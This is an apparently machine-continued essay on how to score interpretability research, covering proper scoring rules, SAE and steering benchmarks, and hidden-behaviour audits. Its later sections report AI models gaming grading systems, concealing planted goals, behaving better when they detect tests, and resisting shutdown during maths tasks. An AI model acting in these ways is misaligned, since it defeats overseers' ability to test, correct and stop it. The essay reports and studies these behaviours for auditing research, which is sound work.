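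Guo and colleagues list this same rule for their SAE audit. If they had asked Qwen3-14B for probabilities and scored them this way, they could have learned which action its beliefs supported, but not whether those beliefs were accurate in any other respect. Contrary to Hullman's claim, researchers who build the belief score from a single yes-or-no decision do substitute action for belief, because they reward people only for the part of the belief that affects that decision.

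Ignoring payoffs and scoring each stated probability by its distance from the truth, with a bad model counted as 1 and a clean one as 0, can reward people for saying things they don't believe. Suppose Omar believes there is a 0.63 probability that a model is bad. He expects an average distance of about 0.47 if he reports that probability, but only 0.37 if he claims to be certain that the model is bad.

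Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives a stranger example. Someone is about to draw a ball from an urn containing one red, one green and one blue ball. Whichever ball is drawn, a person who gives each colour a probability of one third is off by a total of 4/3, while a person who gives each colour a probability of zero is off by only 1.

### Averaging over every threshold

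Combining many decisions can produce a strictly proper rule. Suppose a false alarm carries a loss of *t* and a miss carries a loss of 1 − *t*, where *t* is between 0 and 1. An auditor whose belief is *x* expects to lose (1 − *x*)*t* by flagging the model and *x*(1 − *t*) by passing it. Flagging is better when *x* is greater than *t*, so each value of *t* is the threshold for a different decision. The more a developer wants to avoid misses relative to false alarms, the lower their threshold.

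Now suppose that nobody knows which threshold will apply, and that all are equally likely. One can work out the average loss from holding belief *x*:

1. If the model is bad, the auditor loses 1 − *t* at every threshold from *x* to 1, because they pass the model. The average loss is ∫ₓ¹ (1 − *t*) d*t* = (1 − *x*)²/2.
2. If the model is clean, the auditor loses *t* at every threshold from 0 to *x*, because they flag it. The average loss is ∫₀ˣ *t* d*t* = *x*²/2.

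With *s* equal to 1 for a bad model and 0 for a clean one, both results are the same formula:

average loss = ½(*s* − *x*)²

This is half the squared error of the belief. The average squared error over many predictions is called the Brier score. If the correct belief is *q*, a person who states *x* instead adds ½(*x* − *q*)² to their expected loss. This extra loss is zero only when *x* equals *q*, so the score is strictly proper. The extra loss comes from the thresholds between *x* and *q*, where the wrong belief leads to the wrong action.

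When the readout fires and the correct belief is 0.63, reporting 0.51 adds about 0.007 to the penalty over all thresholds, 0.45 adds about 0.016, and 0.99 adds about 0.065. The accuracy rule penalised Maria's 0.45 but not 0.99. Over all thresholds, 0.99 is four times as bad as 0.45, because it would mislead anyone who wanted to flag only models that were, for example, at least 80% likely to be bad.

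A researcher could apply this in a study by asking auditors for a probability, then drawing a random threshold and making the decision for them by comparing the two. Levinstein describes a similar arrangement in which someone will be offered a bet at a random price. In that case, the Brier score is the right measure of how useful their belief will be to them.

The result is an instance of a more general one. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, gave a method for comparing forecasters that includes every proper scoring rule as a special case, along with every simple choice between two actions. Levinstein explains the connection with a function *m*(*t*), which combines how likely someone is to face a decision with threshold *t* and how much will be at stake if they do. The loss from belief *x* is then

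∫ₓ¹ (1 − *t*) *m*(*t*) d*t* if the model is bad, and ∫₀ˣ *t* *m*(*t*) d*t* if it is clean.

If *m* is positive at practically every threshold, the rule is strictly proper. Apart from a few uninteresting exceptions, every proper rule arises in roughly this way. Valuing accurate belief for its own sake, as measured by any of these rules, therefore amounts to valuing good action across many possible problems.

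This affects the value of interpretability tools. In the version of the audit with 10 bad models in 100, the readout did not help an auditor who wanted to be accurate. But it changes the correct probability that a model is bad from 0.10 to 0.31 when it fires and to 0.03 when it does not. Averaged over all thresholds, it reduces the expected loss from 0.045 to about 0.037. The gain comes from auditors whose threshold lies between 0.03 and 0.31, such as one who considers a miss five times as serious as a false alarm.

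Gao's case for ambitious interpretability has a similar structure, since nobody yet knows which decisions people will have to make about much more powerful AI. If a researcher knows the decision, it makes sense to measure success at making it. Nanda's team tries to put itself in this position by choosing a proxy task. The less a researcher knows about the decision, the stronger the reason to score beliefs with a strictly proper rule.

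### Some errors matter more than others

The Brier score weights every threshold equally, which is a substantial assumption. If Levinstein puts more weight on thresholds close to 0 and 1, setting *m*(*t*) to 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), he gets the log score. The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability a person gave to what turned out to be true.

The choice of scoring rule can change which of two mistakes counts as worse. Suppose the correct probability that a model has a hidden goal is 1%, and an auditor says 0.01%. Under squared error, this mistake is about a hundredth as bad as saying 60% when the correct probability is 50%. Under the log score, it is nearly twice as bad. A developer who would hold back a model over a 1% risk of a hidden goal, but not over a 0.01% risk, should prefer the log score here.

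The log score can exaggerate differences that nobody would act on. Levinstein says it matters whether the chance of his house burning down is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand, because he would pay quite a bit for insurance in the first case. It makes no practical difference whether the chance is one in a million or one in ten million.

The weights even affect which investigation is worth doing. In another of Levinstein's examples, Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that her baseball team will win. She can find out who is pitching, which would move her belief to either 75% or 25%, or she can take a one-in-five chance of learning the result for certain. The Brier score favours finding out about the pitcher, with an expected loss of 0.1875 against 0.2. The log score favours the gamble, at roughly 0.55 against 0.56. Someone choosing between a tool that gives weak evidence every time and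 a method that occasionally settles the question has the same problem, and an appeal to accuracy won't solve it. (Sometimes one source of information is better for every decision, and then the weights don't matter.)

### Whether accuracy can be a goal in its own right

Philosophers of science have had a related dispute. In 1953, Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgements because they accept hypotheses. Since evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, they have to decide how much is enough, and this depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, they should want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

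Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decisions to other people, who may use the same hypothesis for many purposes with different stakes. Isaac Levi defended acceptance but held that scientists' aims in accepting a hypothesis, such as finding the truth and relieving ignorance, are distinct from the practical aims of whoever uses the result.

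The averaging argument supports part of Jeffrey's reply. An auditor who reports a probability of 0.63 can serve both a developer who flags models above 0.2 and one who flags them above 0.9. But Rudner's point still applies when someone judges how good the probabilities are, because they have to decide which errors matter most.

Epistemic utility theory develops the idea of separate aims mathematically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* explains that these arguments rely on the purely epistemic value of a state of mind, not on the results of the choices it leads to. For example, suppose that a true belief scores *R* and a false one scores −*W*, where *W* is larger than *R*. Someone who believes two propositions that can't both be true scores *R* − *W* at best and −2*W* at worst. Suspending judgement on both would score zero, which is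 better than either result, so holding both beliefs is irrational.

One version of the theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* calls Credal Veritism, holds that any other virtue of a degree of belief must derive from its accuracy. Levinstein agrees that accuracy is the only epistemic good, but he thinks its value comes from practical success. He points out that the main arguments of people who want to exclude practical value work only if the measure of accuracy is strictly proper, and that this requirement is hard to justify from the nature of accuracy alone. The practical account can justify it, since a person who can't rule out any threshold should use a strictly proper rule. Levinstein allows that someone may yet find a purely epistemic reason.

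The theorem shows that anyone who scores a belief with a proper rule ranks reports in the same way as someone who cares about a certain mixture of decisions. It does not settle which side is right about the source of the value, so a person can accept it and still want the truth for its own sake. Levinstein also assumes, for simplicity, that people attach no direct value to what they believe. Bau rejects this assumption in his argument for scientific curiosity, so the theorem can't be used to refute him.

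The two accounts differ in practice over how much weight each question gets. To score everything a person believes, Levinstein adds up the scores for individual propositions, giving more weight to those people are likely to act on. Whether it will rain counts for much more than whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand. On this practical account, Bau's questions about what meaning and agency are would get little weight unless someone's decisions were likely to depend on them. Bau could use the same scoring rule for each answer but weight the questions by how much the answers would change people's view of themselves. Decision theory gives both sides a common way to measure accuracy but doesn't settle how to weight the questions.

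### Knowing why

An accurate probability may also seem to leave out what people want from an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a scientific explanation as an answer to a "why" question. They compare a model that gives only predictions to an oracle. The model's track record may be a good reason to believe a prediction, but the model gives no reason related to the prediction's subject.

Suppose one auditor gets "0.63" from such an oracle whenever the readout fires, and another arrives at 0.63 by understanding what the bad data did to the model. They get the same Brier score for the audit. Someone who just runs the model can even score perfectly on every question about what it will say without understanding how it solves a problem.

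The best reply is that these tests include too few questions. Someone with the wrong explanation of the clock-arithmetic network could still predict its answers. But someone who knows the real algorithm should be better at predicting how those answers will change if a researcher removes one of the waves the network uses to represent numbers. Both people can state probabilities, and the researcher can then remove the wave and score their predictions. Knowledge of why a model does something can therefore be scored as the accuracy of a person's beliefs about how the model would behave if parts of it were different.

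Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account of understanding, which connects it with compression, makes this reply more plausible. On their account, someone understands a set of observations if they have an explanation that is shorter than the data and lets them reproduce it or predict new data. For example, an idealised pendulum's position over time reduces to an equation and a starting point. Someone who understands should therefore be able to answer questions they haven't seen before. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that compression isn't enough, because a zip file doesn't obviously give anyone more understanding than the original. But a zip file would be little help to someone answering new questions without a computer, so a test under those conditions would distinguish it from an explanation that gives understanding.

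New concepts are harder to score. Before researchers had the idea of an induction head, nobody could have assigned a probability to the claim that one was responsible for a model's behaviour. Someone who learns the concept therefore has no earlier belief about that claim to correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention a companion paper by Ayonrinde on teaching people "Machine Concepts". The chess concepts from AlphaZero are an example of what such teaching could achieve.

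Levinstein's framework has a similar gap, because the score depends on how finely a person divides up the possibilities. Alice may treat taking an umbrella as a bet on rain until she distinguishes light rain from heavy rain, and then treat it as a bet on heavy rain only. Levinstein has no general answer to how fine the division should be, but leans towards the finest one the person can think of. Learning a new concept changes which divisions a person can think of, so their scores before and after may not cover the same questions.

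Researchers can partly get around this by asking questions that don't use the new concept. For example, a chess player can choose a move in an unfamiliar position before and after a lesson, even without a name for the idea behind the best move. If their choices improve after the lesson, the concept has helped them answer questions they could already understand. This works only if the concept matters in the chosen positions, and someone has to understand the concept to choose them.

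### The price of a wider test

Researchers who test understanding by measuring people's beliefs across a wide set of questions have to decide how much each kind of question counts. Suppose explanation A reduces people's squared error by 0.10 on questions about a model's outputs, but does not reduce it on questions about changes to the model's internals. Explanation B reduces it by 0.02 on outputs and 0.12 on changes. B is better if both kinds count equally (0.07 against 0.05), but A is better if outputs count for four fifths of the total (0.08 against 0.04). These figures are invented, but the ranking could depend on the weights in any real comparison where each explanation does better on some questions, and a researcher who reports only the total hides the choice of weights.

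The questions also need known answers. Guo and colleagues say that their framework applies to any use where one can define the true state and people are uncertain about it. Interpretability researchers have an unusual advantage because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, they can intervene on a network at any point and repeat an experiment perfectly. They can therefore generate many questions about what would happen and find out the answers. Such experiments don't help with a question like whether a model means to deceive someone if people disagree about what would make the answer yes.

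People's actions sometimes change the outcome being predicted. A commenter on Hullman's blog post, who worked on predicting when hospital patients would deteriorate, points out that patients who respond to treatment may never show the predicted outcome. A correct warning can then look like a false alarm. Levinstein avoids this problem by assuming that a person's actions don't affect the fact in question. That assumption holds when an auditor wants to know how developers trained a model, but it can fail when the question is whether the model will cause harm, because developers may repair it after a warning.

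Researchers also can't list every question in advance. A fixed list misses discoveries that nobody was looking for, and people who know the list can design explanations to suit it. One precaution is to have someone else write new questions after the explanation is finished. This makes the test fairer but takes more work and more participants, and the new questions are still limited to what their writer thought to ask.

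Researchers must also limit the time and tools that people have, since anyone who can run the model can look up many of the answers. The result then depends on both the explanation and the kind of reader. A circuit diagram that helps a specialist who has an hour may be useless to a developer who has five minutes.

Someone could accept all this and still insist that understanding why something happens has value apart from any question it helps answer. No score could prove them wrong. But they could not use this value to choose between two explanations unless they could say what a person who understood one would know that a person who understood the other would not, and that would give researchers another question to ask.

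## What tests on language models show about usefulness and understanding

Experiments on language models suggest that understanding a model better is only loosely connected to being able to do more with it, so researchers may not be able to judge one by measuring the other. Researchers have changed a model's behaviour while knowing little about why the change worked, and standard interpretability methods have produced convincing explanations of networks that had learned nothing.

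### Sparse autoencoders against a simpler probe

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published disappointing results on SAEs. These results, together with similar findings from other groups, led Nanda's team to cut back its SAE research. Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check an SAE's features against directly, so Smith and colleagues looked for a practical test. They reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help people catch models that fake good behaviour, SAEs should already make something possible that simpler tools did not.

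They chose the task of detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. They then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks not in the training data. Some of these prompts only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in an alarming sentence.

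One detector was a linear probe that could use all the activations at one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model. The others were SAE probes, which could use only one or a few SAE features. The researchers didn't expect the SAE probes to win on familiar kinds of prompt, but thought they might do better on new kinds, because a detector with fewer inputs has fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns.

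The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on new ones. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit even its training prompts. With about 20 features, a probe did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the linear probe on new ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

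To find out why, the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's approximation of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This lowered the AUROC by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on new ones, so the SAE was discarding useful information. They couldn't fully explain the result. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses, or the SAE might have missed some of those concepts. They were no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should have beaten the linear probe, so although they knew which tool to use, they still didn't know which part of their reasoning was wrong. The linear probe didn't explain much either, since the direction it found may mix many concepts.

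SAEs did help the researchers debug their data. One of the features that best separated the two kinds of training prompt seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a detector could have done well just by looking for question marks. The researchers corrected this before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) exposed similar flaws using simpler methods, such as looking at the texts that most strongly activated a linear probe.

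### Detecting a concept and producing it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared more methods on two small Gemma 2 models. It tested 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, at each of two layers per model. In the detection task, a method had to distinguish texts that contained a concept from texts that did not. In the steering task, the method had to make the model work the concept into its answer to an ordinary instruction.

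A language model gave each steered answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The researchers combined the grades with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any grade is zero, so a method couldn't score well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignore the question. The table shows scores averaged over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
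|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small number of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
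| Counting the words in the text | 0.914 | – |

The linear probe was one of the best methods for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering. A direction that reveals whether a concept is present may not produce the concept when added to the activations. Detection and steering also diverged in the two SAE rows, where using labelled examples to choose the feature greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse.

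A high detection score is also weak evidence that anyone understands the model. Counting words scored 0.914 without using the model's activations, probably because the language model that wrote the test data tended to use certain words for each concept. Prompting steered best, and it requires no knowledge of the model's internals. Its advantage grew with model size, as its score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma to 1.07 on the larger one while ReFT-r1's did not improve.

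Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor labels were partly to blame for the SAEs' results. Language models had labelled the features, and the labels often described particular words instead of broader ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested the effect of better labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched each tag to SAE features that were active in posts with the tag but rarely in others, then kept the best matches.

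With these labels, SAE features from several forums steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA had in Wu and colleagues' study, but prompting still did better. The comparison with LoRA is less favourable to SAEs than it seems, because LoRA was scored on that study's concepts. Prompting did better on the new labels than on the old ones, perhaps because the new ones were simpler, and LoRA might have improved too.

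Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to a model, and they do not recommend SAEs for controlling models in products. They think steering is more useful to researchers, as a way to check labels. If strengthening a feature makes the model write about baseball, the label "baseball" probably isn't just a quirk of the posts used to choose it. Their pipeline included a filter for features that strongly affected the model's output, but removing the filter made little difference. Features chosen only because they matched a tag usually had the effect the tag suggested.

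This is some evidence that understanding a feature is linked to being able to use it. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, found a weaker link when they compared whole SAEs. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each feature and use the description to predict which new texts would activate it. They measured steering as Wu and colleagues did.

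The rankings of SAEs by interpretability and by steering performance had a Kendall correlation of 0.298. Without ties, this is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The more interpretable of two SAEs was therefore also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The researchers then selected the features that most changed how confident the model's next-word predictions were. This improved steering scores by an average of 52.5% over the best earlier selection method, but the correlation between interpretability and steering performance fell to about zero.

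The two results are compatible. Jørgensen and Hansen asked whether features with well-supported labels do what the labels suggest, and many features can do so even in an SAE that is mediocre on average. The interpretability score that Wang and colleagues used measures how well one can predict when a feature is active. This is a form of detection, and the table above shows that good detectors can be poor at steering. Their finding is good evidence against using this score to choose an SAE for steering, but it doesn't show that deeper knowledge of a feature would be useless.

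### Looking for something nobody has named

In all these tests, the researchers knew which concept they wanted before they started. Another position paper, *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), argues that this explains most of the negative results. Researchers who already know the concept can collect examples of it and train a probe, but they can't do this for a concept they have yet to discover. The paper suggests using SAEs to find unexpected biases in a model's decisions, or unknown factors that predict patients' health.

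Nanda's team holds much the same view. It considers SAEs powerful for discovery, but thinks that a researcher who already knows what to study should build a dataset instead. But discovery is hard to score because nobody knows how much there was to find. Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding something in a model and asking other people to find it.

In a 2025 experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden goal, which was to exploit flaws in the automated systems that grade answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three identified the goal using SAEs, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of the data. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not identify the goal.

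The fourth team lacked both the training data and access to the model's internals, so we can't tell whether access to the internals made the difference. Given the suspicious documents that Nanda's team pointed out, a team with the data but without the weights might also have succeeded. The experiment shows that people can uncover a hidden goal under favourable conditions, but not how much interpretability methods contributed.

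*AuditBench* (2026) offers a more systematic comparison. It consists of 56 language models with hidden behaviours, some subtle and some obvious, including models trained not to confess. An AI agent investigates each model using whichever tools the researchers give it. The researchers can then compare how well a tool performs when tested alone with how much it helps the agent.

The researchers found a "tool-to-agent gap", in which tools that did well in their own tests often failed to make the investigator more successful. Some tools that use a model's internals helped, but the investigator did best with black-box tools. The most effective of these had other language models write varied prompts for the model under investigation.

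The gap may exist because the investigator failed to use the information a tool provided, as the simulated auditor seemed to do with SAE features, or because the tool provided only information the investigator could already get by talking to the model. The calculations that Guo and colleagues propose could help researchers distinguish between these explanations.

The investigator also found planted behaviours more easily in models that had learned them from synthetic documents than in models that had learned them from demonstrations, and less easily in models trained more effectively not to confess. A tool that helps with one kind of planted behaviour may help less with another, or with a behaviour that nobody planted. The investigator was an AI agent, and human auditors might use the same tools better or worse.

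### Control without understanding, and understanding without internals

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour and found that the rate had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model could still have been unsafe, because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved especially well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's group partly corrected for this by subtracting a steering vector for awareness of being tested, and the model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

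The result was immediately useful because it gave Anthropic a reason not to trust the zero, and the researchers didn't need to know how the model recognised tests. Nanda's team says it would have expected SAEs to make steering against such an abstract concept easier, but the SAEs did no better than simple steering vectors.

However, knowing more about the steering vector would help someone interpret the 8%. The vector might contain something related to bad behaviour as well as awareness of tests, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the misbehaviour. Nanda's team doesn't think this happened but considers it important to check. The team also asks whether the vector represents awareness of tests or of fictional scenarios in general. Anthropic could decide that its tests were unreliable without answering these questions, but it couldn't safely treat 8% as the model's rate of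 misbehaviour in ordinary use.

Nanda's team investigated shutdown resistance without examining the model's internals. A model works through a series of maths problems and learns that it will be shut down before it has finished them, but it can prevent the shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's most capable models, sometimes prevented it even when explicitly asked to allow it. The team wanted to know whether the model was trying to preserve itself or had a more innocent reason.

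Methods that use internals take a lot of resources to apply to such a large model, so the researchers began by reading its written reasoning. The model appeared to be confused. It couldn't both complete the problems and allow the shutdown, and it sometimes prioritized the problems. When the researchers stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

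The prompt was a real test, since a model trying to keep running might have resisted the clearer instruction too. But a model trying to keep running while appearing obedient might also have complied once it had no excuse. The written reasoning counts against this, but only if it accurately records why the model acted as it did. The explanation may also apply only to Gemini. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, still occasionally resisted after the same change.

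The researchers learned why the model behaved as it did, much as one might explain a colleague's mistake, but they did not learn how the network weighs conflicting instructions. Someone like Gao would want to know this before predicting how a very different model would behave. The simpler explanation was probably enough to decide whether to treat the incident as a sign of a dangerous motive.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

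In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If someone runs 1,000 tests on pure noise and accepts any result that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, about 50 will look like real findings.

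Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability research has a similar problem. They replaced the weights of BERT, an older language model, with random numbers, then gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Although the randomized network had learned nothing, a probe trained on its activations predicted better than chance whether a review was positive or negative.

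A probe can predict sentiment from a random network's activations because the network scrambles its input but does not erase it. The activations still depend on which words are in the sentence, and the probe can learn that some words are more common in positive reviews. The probe's success may show that the activations contain information about sentiment, but it does not show that the network has learned to represent sentiment.

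More sophisticated methods have the same weakness. Méloux and colleagues cite a study that found apparently interpretable SAE features in transformers with random weights. They also cite a proof that existing methods that match a network to a proposed algorithm by swapping activations and observing the effect can, in general, produce explanations of random networks. This matters for Gao's approach because a good fit between explanation and model is weak evidence for the explanation if the same method could have found an equally good one for a network with nothing to explain.

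Their immediate remedy is to run the same analysis on networks with the same design but random weights. For example, a researcher could compare the trained network with 99 random ones. If training had made no difference to the result, the trained network would get the highest score only about one time in a hundred. When Méloux and colleagues applied a test of this kind to probes, it eliminated some false discoveries and substantially reduced the remaining effects.

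They consider this a very low bar. A finding can pass it and still be wrong, because several incompatible explanations may fit the same trained network. Suppose a network has two separate routes to the right answer, and either is enough. One researcher disables everything outside route A, sees that the network still works, and concludes that route A is the mechanism. Another does the same with route B. Disabling either route alone changes nothing, so a third researcher might conclude that neither matters. A comparison with random networks wouldn't settle the disagreement, since both routes are products of training.

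In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if different values of it would lead to different observations. In the example, the explanation isn't identifiable from tests that keep or disable one route at a time, but disabling both together would reveal that there are two. Méloux and colleagues propose that researchers treat an explanation as an estimate and report how uncertain they are about it. Researchers would also state which alternatives they are considering and which questions the explanation has to answer, including questions about interventions. If several explanations fit equally well, the reported uncertainty should be large.

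A simple average can also misrepresent how interpretable an SAE is. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE in which nearly all the features stand for particular pairs of words, while a few uninterpretable features account for most of the reconstruction of the activations. Suppose that 990 features score 0.9 for interpretability and are each active on 0.1% of words, while the other 10 score 0.1 and are each active on half of all words. The simple average is 0.89. Weighting each feature by how often it is active lowers the average to 0.23, which better describes the features active on a typical word. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting both averages.

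Like the pragmatists, Méloux and colleagues value explanations for helping people predict and control a system. But their criticism also applies to practical tests. A probe on a random network might classify film reviews well enough to be useful. Anyone who judged it only by its accuracy would have no reason to notice that it revealed nothing about what the network had learned.

### Training assistants to explain activations

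Some researchers now train AI models to explain neural networks. Besides Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, they have built activation oracles, language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Jacob Steinhardt of the research organisation Transluce makes a general case for this approach in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), partly a reply to Nanda and Gao. He thinks pragmatic researchers pay too little attention to how networks combine simple computations into complicated ones, and he finds ambitious interpretability very indirect and possibly unachievable.

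Steinhardt proposes training an assistant on a task that it can't do well without learning something important about a model's internals. Such tasks include predicting the result of an intervention and finding the neurons that turn a certain behaviour on or off. Researchers would also design the assistant so that people could extract what it had learned.

Steinhardt's main example is the Predictive Concept Decoder. Its encoder reduces a model's activations to a short list of concepts, and its decoder predicts what the model will write from that list alone. The researchers first train both parts on a large amount of web text, then train the system to answer people's questions, still using only the list. He thinks that with enough data and computing power, such an assistant should come to understand the model completely, and that people could often check its individual answers.

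Even if he is right, the assistant would have the complete understanding, while people would have only the answers to the questions they thought to ask. This could be enough for Nanda's purposes, but it is far from what Bau means by empowerment. Steinhardt suggests rewarding the assistant according to how well people perform after reading its answers, using another language model in their place if necessary. But that model would have to find the same things difficult as people do, or the assistant could learn to give answers that only a language model could use.

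An assistant can also predict a model's behaviour well without learning much about how the model works. Activations contain a great deal of information about the prompt, so the assistant might reconstruct the prompt from them and then guess what any language model would write next. Passing the information through a list of concepts doesn't prevent this, since the list could just describe the prompt. Researchers could check by training a second assistant that sees the prompt but not the activations. Only the first assistant's advantage over the second would be evidence that it had found something in the activations that wasn't evident from the prompt.

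Answers about what a model intended or noticed are harder to check. Méloux and colleagues warn that explanations in ordinary language are especially prone to false discoveries, because people can always invent a plausible story afterward. Their comparison with random networks could help here too. An assistant might reasonably fail to make sense of activations unlike any it had trained on. But if it described a random network's plans as confidently as a trained model's, its confidence would not indicate whether it was right.

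Models with planted behaviours allow a more direct check, because researchers know some of the right answers. Researchers could ask an assistant about models like those in *AuditBench* and see whether it describes the hidden behaviour, and whether it reports similar behaviour in models that have none. They would still have to test whether its answers help an investigator, since other tools have performed well when tested alone but failed to help investigators.

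### A weaker baseline

A commenter under Steinhardt's post hopes that developers could use short lists of concepts to argue that a model is safe, and finds the model's written reasoning promising for much the same reasons. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its new model GPT-6 Astra had become less useful for monitoring what the model was doing. Reading this reasoning takes less effort than most other methods that interpretability researchers have to outperform, and it may now be easier to outperform.

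Researchers should therefore repeat comparisons on new models before relying on results from old ones, especially if the best method was reading the model's reasoning. When a model's reasoning is uninformative, investigators can still use other black-box methods, such as the most effective tools in *AuditBench*, which wrote varied prompts. Methods that use internals don't become more accurate just because the reasoning is uninformative.

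Researchers could still test an explanation by changing the prompt, as they did in the shutdown investigation, but they would have more trouble deciding what to test if the model's reasoning were less informative. Tools that suggest hypotheses from a model's activations could then be worth the effort, even if some of the hypotheses were wrong, as long as researchers had an independent way to test them.

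## What explanations do to people's beliefs and decisions

In both the SAE audit and *AuditBench*, an AI model stood in for the human investigator. Researchers have run many experiments with people, but most used simpler explanations of a single prediction, such as a text with the influential words highlighted. The best-controlled of these experiments suggest that explanations make people more willing to follow an AI's advice without making them much better at judging when the advice is right. Whether their decisions improve then depends largely on how good the advice is.

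### What the meta-analyses found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured how well people did alone, how well an AI did alone, and how well people did with the AI's help. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. People with an AI's help did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to them.

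This meta-analysis covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers, though Guo and colleagues cite it as covering 370 studies. One experiment can supply several effect sizes, for example by testing several kinds of explanation against the same control group, so there were far fewer than 370 independent tests.

The result is also weaker evidence against explanations than it seems. The experiments with explanations differed from those without in other ways, such as the task, the participants and the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that an explanation's effect depends on the type of AI, but they had too few studies to check. Explanations could help in some settings and hurt in others even if their average effect is close to zero.

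*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update on generative AI, used AI agents to find 420 papers and extract 1,955 effect sizes from them. The overall results were similar, with people and AI together doing better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). This time, however, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone (*p* = 0.002).

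This may be a real change, because a chatbot's explanation can include facts the reader didn't know, while highlighted words can't. But Vaccaro and colleagues call these tests exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and they checked only small samples of the agents' work. The gain is also measured against people working alone, and people can achieve such a gain just by following an AI that is better at the task than they are.

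### Fake hotel reviews

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) tested explanations more directly by giving groups of crowd workers different kinds of help in telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and other crowd workers had written the fakes. A simple classifier, which treats each word as evidence for one answer or the other, classified 87% of the test reviews correctly. Each participant practised on three reviews, then judged 20 more, with a bonus for every correct answer.

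Some participants saw only the review. Others also saw the classifier's answer, alone or with an explanation. One kind of explanation was a heatmap that shaded the ten words with the most weight. Another was a pair of similar reviews, one genuine and one fake.

| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Review and the classifier's answer | 61.9% |
| The same, with two similar reviews | 69.7% |
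| The same, with a heatmap | 72.5% |
| The classifier's answer and a statement that it is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Another group saw the classifier's answer with a random heatmap, whose shaded words had nothing to do with the classifier. In their reanalysis, Guo and colleagues estimate that accuracy rose by 0.10 with real heatmaps (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.13), by 0.08 with similar reviews (0.04 to 0.11) and by 0.07 with random heatmaps (0.03 to 0.10). These gains must be relative to people who saw the classifier's answer without an explanation, since they match the differences from that group's accuracy of 61.9%. Compared with people who saw only the review, the gain from real heatmaps would have been about 0.21, but most people would credit half of that to the classifier's answer.

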